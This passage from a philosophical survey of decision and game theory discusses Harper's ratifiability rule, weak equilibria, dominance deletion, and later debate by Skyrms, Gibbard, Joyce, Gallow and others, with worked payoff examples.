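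That seems right, but the explanation need not involve the tree. If Row rules out R before she starts, because a mixture always beats it, and splits her probability equally between A and L, the Darwin rule does lead to (L, l). Column then has a reason to prefer l. The probability of l passes 0.6 at the third step, and from then on L gains on A.

### The same answers from the table

One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. Once R is removed from the Kreps and Wilson game, l weakly dominates r, because they tie against A and l does better against L. Once r is also removed, Row prefers L to A. In the threat game, b weakly dominates a, and once a is removed, Row prefers D. Both of Harper's solutions therefore follow from the payoff table alone.

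Harper knew this and found it somewhat surprising. In a note to the 1993 paper, he reports a procedure that first drops every strategy that isn't part of any equilibrium and then deletes weakly dominated strategies in stages. It gave the right result in every game in his 1991 paper, including those where his analysis had depended on the game tree.

A more general result supports the case for tables. In *Common Reasoning About Admissibility*, Bicchieri and Schulte (1996) prove that in finite games whose players never forget what they knew or did, repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies gives the same answer from the tree as from the table. In the tree, Bicchieri and Schulte judge a strategy only at the points that someone following it could reach. The theorem is less useful for the Kreps and Wilson game, because it covers only unmixed strategies, and none of these dominates R. The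 procedure therefore deletes nothing from either the tree or the table.

Avoiding weakly dominated strategies also needs a justification. If Column is certain that Row will comply, he loses nothing by planning to be aggressive. Bicchieri and Schulte therefore require each player to begin by giving every strategy of the other player some positive probability. Harper's best-reply priors instead give zero probability to everything except best replies. So the table yields his answers only if we add a principle that his test lacks and that conflicts with the beliefs the test uses.

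The order of deletion can matter too. Harper deleted all the weakly dominated strategies at each stage, which fixes the order, and Bicchieri and Schulte defend the same rule. In *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (1996), Hillas and Kohlberg object that such procedures are poorly motivated because they depend on assuming that a strategy deleted later is far more likely than one deleted earlier. In their example, deleting two dominated strategies together leads to a single outcome, while deleting only one of them first leaves each player with two strategies.

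Hillas and Kohlberg find only one procedure of this kind well motivated. It deletes weakly dominated strategies in the first round, and after that deletes a strategy only if another does better against everything that remains. This is enough for the threat game, where it deletes a in the first round and C in the next. In the Kreps and Wilson game it deletes R in the first round, but l and r still tie against A, so r and A both remain. To remove r, one has to say what Column would believe if Row unexpectedly gave him a move, which is the doubtful step in Harper's argument from the tree.

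Deletion also rules out more equilibria than Harper's test when the players actually move simultaneously. In the table that opened the discussion of equilibrium, Up weakly dominates Down, so deletion removes Down and with it the weak equilibrium (Down, Right). Harper's test keeps both, because Column could not respond to Row's switch to Up. Using deletion in place of the tree therefore means giving up some of the weak equilibria that Harper defended. The even mixture in matching pennies survives deletion, because neither heads nor tails dominates the other.

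## Replies and later debate, 1985 to 2026

Harper's defence of weak equilibria depends on the disputed rule that a rational agent must choose among her ratifiable options. Without this rule, a player of matching pennies has no reason to prefer the even mixture to heads or tails. Philosophers argued from 1985 onwards about the rule and about what players have to know for it to apply.

### Must a rational choice be ratifiable?

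Rabinowicz thought not. The example at the heart of his argument resembled Skyrms's shell game, as Harper acknowledged. Harper's way out of the ten-cent choice there was to mix shells 2 and 3 in the ratio 2 to 1. If the agent's beliefs about the prediction have the same proportions, the two shells tie:

Shell 2: 2/3 × $10 + 1/3 × $200 = $73.33

Shell 3: 2/3 × $100 + 1/3 × $20 = $73.33

These are copying beliefs, though. If the agent chose shell 2 with probability 2/3, a predictor who cares only about being right would predict shell 2 every time, and the agent would then want the $100 under shell 3. In a note, Weirich gives an equilibrium for that version, in which the agent chooses shells 2 and 3 with equal probability and the predictor predicts shell 2 with probability 2/3. This equilibrium is also worth $73.33, so Harper's answer still holds with a different mixture.

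Rabinowicz also discussed games in which players cannot mix. Skyrms presents one whose only equilibrium has each player choose a strategy that both of that player's other strategies weakly dominate. Matching pennies has this structure if someone else puts up a dollar as the prize and either player may refuse to show a coin. Row wins the dollar if the coins match, Column wins it if they differ, and nobody gets anything if either player refuses.

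| | Heads | Refuse | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Refuse** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

If Row supposes that she will show heads, she expects Column to show tails and would rather show tails herself. Supposing that she will show tails likewise makes her prefer heads. Supposing that she will refuse need not give her a reason to switch, because she may then believe that Column will refuse too, in which case her choice doesn't affect her payoff. Under Harper's rule, both players should therefore refuse, although showing a coin costs nothing and might win a dollar. If they can randomize, showing heads or tails with equal probability also gives Row no reason to switch, and under Harper's rule she should choose this over refusing as long as she thinks Column might show a coin.

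Adding an option can also change the rule's advice about the old ones. If the agent in the shell game has only shells 1 and 2, both are ratifiable, and she takes shell 2 unless she is more than 99% sure that the predictor expects shell 1. Once shell 3 is added, shell 2 is no longer ratifiable, because if she supposes that she takes it, she expects $100 under shell 3. Shell 3 isn't ratifiable either, so if she can't mix, she has to take shell 1.

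The principle of independence of irrelevant alternatives forbids such reversals. Ellery Eells and Harper discussed the principle in a paper on ratifiability and game theory that Skyrms listed in 1990 as forthcoming. A defender of the rule could say that shell 3 is relevant because it gives the agent a reason to regret choosing shell 2, but it is hard to see why that should make ten cents more attractive.

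Weirich proposed a more permissive rule. An agent who supposes that she will take one option may find that she would prefer another. Weirich's rule excludes the first option only if no series of switches, each at least as good as staying put, leads from the second back to the first. If she supposes that she will take shell 2, she prefers shell 3, and vice versa, so neither excludes the other. Among the options that remain, the agent takes the one that pays most when the predictor expects it, which is shell 3 with $20. Weirich proved that at least one option always remains when the number of options is finite, so the rule selects an option even where mixed strategies are unavailable. In matching pennies, it would let a player simply show heads.

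### When randomizing is costly or predictable

Harper's rule often needs a coin that lands unpredictably and can be tossed without losing utility. As Richter pointed out in 1984, a penalty for randomizing can leave an agent with no ratifiable act. Suppose that tossing the coin in Death in Damascus lowers the man's utility by 1 unit. While he supposes that he will toss it, tossing is worth −51 and simply staying is worth −50, so tossing is not ratifiable. Any penalty, however small, would have this effect, because tossing only ties with the alternatives when there is no penalty.

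Equilibrium can also fail to exist. Halpern describes a version of rock-paper-scissors, from work with Rafael Pass, in which randomizing carries a small fee. A player who randomizes could always do better by choosing a single best reply and avoiding the fee, so nobody randomizes in equilibrium. But no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium either. Halpern disagrees with Harper that such cases are pathological, because randomizing takes mental effort. He notes that rock-paper-scissors has a world championship and strategy books, which would be pointless if the best players randomized evenly.

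In other examples, the man is punished for indecision. In one by Weirich, Death notices if the man uses a mixed strategy and finds him wherever he is. In another, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister kills the man at once if he ends up unsure what to do. Going to either city is worth −60, and being unsure is worth −100. Neither city is ratifiable, yet he should clearly pick one. Skyrms allows that an agent who sees that no option is ratifiable may as well maximize utility on her present beliefs and accept the regret.

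Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, doubts that mixing helps much even when it carries no penalty. His example is Andy Egan's Murder Lesion. An agent can shoot a king, which is worth 10 if she hits and −10 if she misses, or refrain, which is worth 0. A brain lesion makes people miss. Thirty percent of people have it, and 70% of them would shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else. If she supposes that she shoots, her probability for the lesion is 75% and shooting is worth −5. If she supposes that she refrains, it is 12.5% and shooting is worth 7.5, so neither act is ratifiable.

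If she lets a random device decide, using it gives her no evidence about her brain, so her probability for the lesion stays at 30%. Shooting is then worth 4, which is more than any mixture of shooting and refraining. Halpern's existence theorem does not apply, because it requires her probability for the lesion to rise as she raises the chance of shooting.

This is a problem for ratifiability as a general rule of choice, but much less of one for Harper's argument about games. Joyce grants that under the usual assumptions of game theory some mixed act is always ratifiable. The other player, unlike a lesion, can anticipate the mixture and respond to it. Joyce's other worry does apply to games. A player can toss the coin and then ignore the result, and in a weak equilibrium she would lose nothing by doing so.

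### What players have to know about themselves

Skyrms derived ratifiable choice differently, from what an agent knows about herself. Suppose she is about to receive some information and knows that she will update on it and then maximize expected utility. She also knows which act she will choose after each possible result, including how she will break ties. Skyrms's lemma is that she already knows she will choose an act that is ratifiable on her present beliefs.

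For example, suppose that either of two weather forecasts would lead an agent to take an umbrella, and a third would not. Learning only that she will take the umbrella amounts to learning that one of the first two forecasts arrived. Taking it is best given each of those forecasts, so it is best given that one or the other arrived. It is therefore best on the supposition that she takes it, which is what ratifiability requires. Skyrms also counts any information she gets from sitting and thinking.

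The lemma makes taking the ten cents in the shell game look less foolish. If the agent can't mix and knows this much about herself, she is sure that she will take shell 1. She is therefore sure that the predictor expected this and left the other shells empty, so ten cents is the most she can get. Rabinowicz's objection applies to agents who know less about themselves. Harper's players nearly have the required knowledge, because they know the right theory of play and that they will follow it.

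Such self-knowledge isn't always possible. In a variant of Death in Damascus that Skyrms calls the Mean Demon, the agent loses 50 if the demon correctly predicts her first act and 100 if he correctly predicts her second. If she can't mix the two acts, neither is ratifiable, so she can't know everything the lemma requires. If she doesn't know how she will break ties, and so doesn't know which act she will choose, she can still know that it will maximize expected utility, but only if she gives probability 2/3 to the demon's having predicted her first act. Both acts then have an expected loss of 33.3, so either one maximizes.

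Robert Aumann had used the same idea in 1987, without isolating it, to prove that common knowledge of rationality leads players with shared prior beliefs to a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, players' acts may depend on related private signals, and nobody gains by departing from the act that goes with her signal. Suppose that, in the three-player betting game from Harper's derivation, Column and the third player see the same coin toss and both go left on heads and right on tails, while Row can't see the coin. Row should pass and the others should follow the coin. This is a correlated equilibrium, although Row never passes in a Nash equilibrium of this game.

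Skyrms reaches a Nash equilibrium by also assuming that the players already know what they will do. Harper's assumption of a single solution that both players know serves the same purpose, but Bernheim refused to treat that assumption as part of rationality. In matching pennies, no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, so the players can know at most that they will randomize.

### McClennen, Gibbard and the smoking gene

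McClennen returned to these questions in two papers that grew out of a 1989 conference. *Rational choice in the context of ideal games* sets out three standard assumptions about ideal games: each player can discover any conclusive reason the other has for a choice, each maximizes expected utility, and each chooses between strategies only by their outcomes. The last assumption makes the puzzle about weak equilibria harder, because a player whose strategies tie can still choose between them only by their outcomes.

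Gibbard replied to McClennen's *The theory of rationality for ideal games* (1992). According to Gibbard, McClennen accepted the standard solution of two-player zero-sum games but denied that expected utility could support it. McClennen concluded that games against rational opponents need a different kind of rationality from decisions about the natural world, where an agent can take her circumstances as given.

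Gibbard answered with a case that has no opponent. Smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, and the same gene makes people reckless enough to smoke despite the danger. The greater the chance of smoking someone gives herself, the more likely she is to have the gene. For illustration, suppose that smoking is worth 1, cancer costs 10, and someone who smokes with chance x has the gene with probability x. Smoking is then worth 1 − 10x and refraining is worth 0. She prefers to smoke if x is below 10% and to refrain if it is above 10%. At exactly 10% she is indifferent, so this is the only ratifiable strategy, and it is only weakly ratifiable.

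The example shows that the oddity arises whenever a choice is evidence about something it can't affect, even without a rational opponent. This supports Harper's use of one theory for both kinds of problem, but it does not show that anyone ought to smoke with 10% probability. Gibbard was unsure what to say about the case and considered whether it might have no ideally rational choice.

Gibbard argues that the reckless driver in McClennen's other objection confuses two conditionals. A player who believes that both sides will work out the rational strategy can accept "if I am going to do A, he expects A," but she can't conclude that "if I were to do A, he would have expected A." If B is the rational strategy, he expects B, and he would be wrong about her if she did A. The two suppositions in Harper's test differ in the same way.

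### An equilibrium in beliefs

Gibbard also offered a way to keep the equilibrium without requiring anyone to randomize. He drew on McClennen's point that a correct theory of rationality might allow several choices. Suppose Dick and Jane play matching pennies, and Jane shows heads without randomizing. If Dick knows only that rational players may show either side, he can think heads and tails equally likely, and Jane can be equally unsure about him. The even probabilities then describe what each believes about the other, so neither has to randomize. Joyce attributes this reading of mixed equilibria to Aumann.

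It also solves the problem of the fee for randomizing in rock-paper-scissors. If each player thinks the other equally likely to choose rock, paper or scissors, all three are best replies, and the fee never applies because neither player randomizes.

There is still an indirect argument for the equilibrium, but it is now an argument about why the players' beliefs should be exactly even. If Dick thought Jane was more likely to choose heads and she knew it, she could work out which side he would show and choose her own side accordingly. Dick, knowing that she could do this, would no longer be unsure about her. Gibbard did not claim to have a complete theory of this kind.

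This reading explains why the weak equilibrium has those probabilities, but it drops Harper's requirement that Jane mix, so she may show heads for certain. I think it is the more believable account of ordinary games, since people do not usually toss coins to choose their moves, but it does not explain why Jane chooses the move she does.

### Recent work on unstable choices

Later writers have mostly moved away from Harper's restriction. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, argues that causal decision theory doesn't need it. On his account, the theory recommends at each moment the act with the highest causal utility given the agent's current beliefs. If its recommendation changes while the man in the Death in Damascus case deliberates, it does so because his evidence has changed.

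Armendt compares this with two stricter views. Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational agent's beliefs are always in equilibrium and that she acts by carrying out the corresponding mixture. Joyce requires the agent to take account of all freely available evidence about what her acts would cause, including evidence from her own inclinations. In Death in Damascus, Joyce's requirement brings the man to even probabilities, after which he may go to either city. Armendt replies that deliberation takes time and effort, so it can be rational to act sooner, and suggests that the advice to "just pick" is compatible with all three views.

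That advice is harder to follow in a game. If a player's way of picking usually favours heads, an opponent who knows this can exploit it. Picking is safe only while the opponent can't predict it, which is close to what Harper assumed about the coin.

Another group of theories treats ratifiability as a matter of degree. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, describes a rule for two options that he, David James Barnett and Abelard Podgorski all support. In Harper's notation, it scores an option x against an alternative y by

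R(x, y) = U_x(x) − U_x(y)

and recommends the option with the higher score. In the Nice Demon, A scores 1 and B scores 2, so the agent should take B whatever she currently expects to do. This avoids Weirich's complaint that Harper's rule relies on outdated beliefs. In the version of Death in Damascus where staying is worth 5 more, staying scores −95 and leaving scores −105. The rule therefore recommends staying, where Harper would have the man toss a coin.

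Jack Spencer objected in 2023 that this kind of rule can forbid an agent from taking the option she knows is best. If she knows that she will choose A in the Nice Demon, she also knows that A pays 1 and B pays nothing, yet the rule requires her to take B. Gallow replies that orthodox causal decision theory has the same problem. Suppose a reliable predictor puts $1 in envelope c if he expects Casey to take c, and $100 in envelope d if he expects Casey to take d. Casey is 99% sure, correctly, that he will take c. If that is enough for knowledge, he knows that c is better. But c has an expected value of 99 cents and d has an expected value of $1, so causal decision theory recommends d. Harper's rule does too, since both envelopes are ratifiable.

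Replacing Harper's rule with a more stable one may require giving up Leonard Savage's principle that an agent who would prefer one act to another whether or not some event occurs should prefer it now. Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that no plausible stable theory satisfies this principle. Skyrms's lemma uses a closely related step when it combines the two forecasts that lead to taking the umbrella. A theory without Savage's principle would need another way to connect self-knowledge with equilibrium.

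Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, considers unstable choices that include a safe option. Suppose the man in Damascus has an option that is certain to avoid Death but is worth −60. If he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, going to either one is worth −50, so causal decision theory recommends taking the risk. Spencer and Ian Wells think he should take the safe option. Solomon replies that the theory recommends the risk only if risk neutrality is assumed, and that its defenders can either drop that assumption or reject the intuition that he should play safe. Harper can't easily drop the assumption, because his proof that ratifiable strategies belong to equilibria treats a mixture's value as the average of the values of its parts.

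*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) comes closer to Harper's approach. It looks for equilibria among an agent's own strategies in a version of Newcomb's problem. It suggests setting aside unstable equilibria, where a slight shift in the agent's probabilities would lead her further away, and choosing the equilibrium with the highest expected causal utility. The Nice Demon has three equilibria: taking A, worth 1; taking B, worth 2; and choosing A with probability 2/3, worth 2/3. The mixture is unstable, because leaning slightly more towards A makes A look better. On this proposal the agent should take B, which has the highest value, as Weirich wanted. The even mixture in Death in Damascus is stable, because leaning towards either city makes the other look better.
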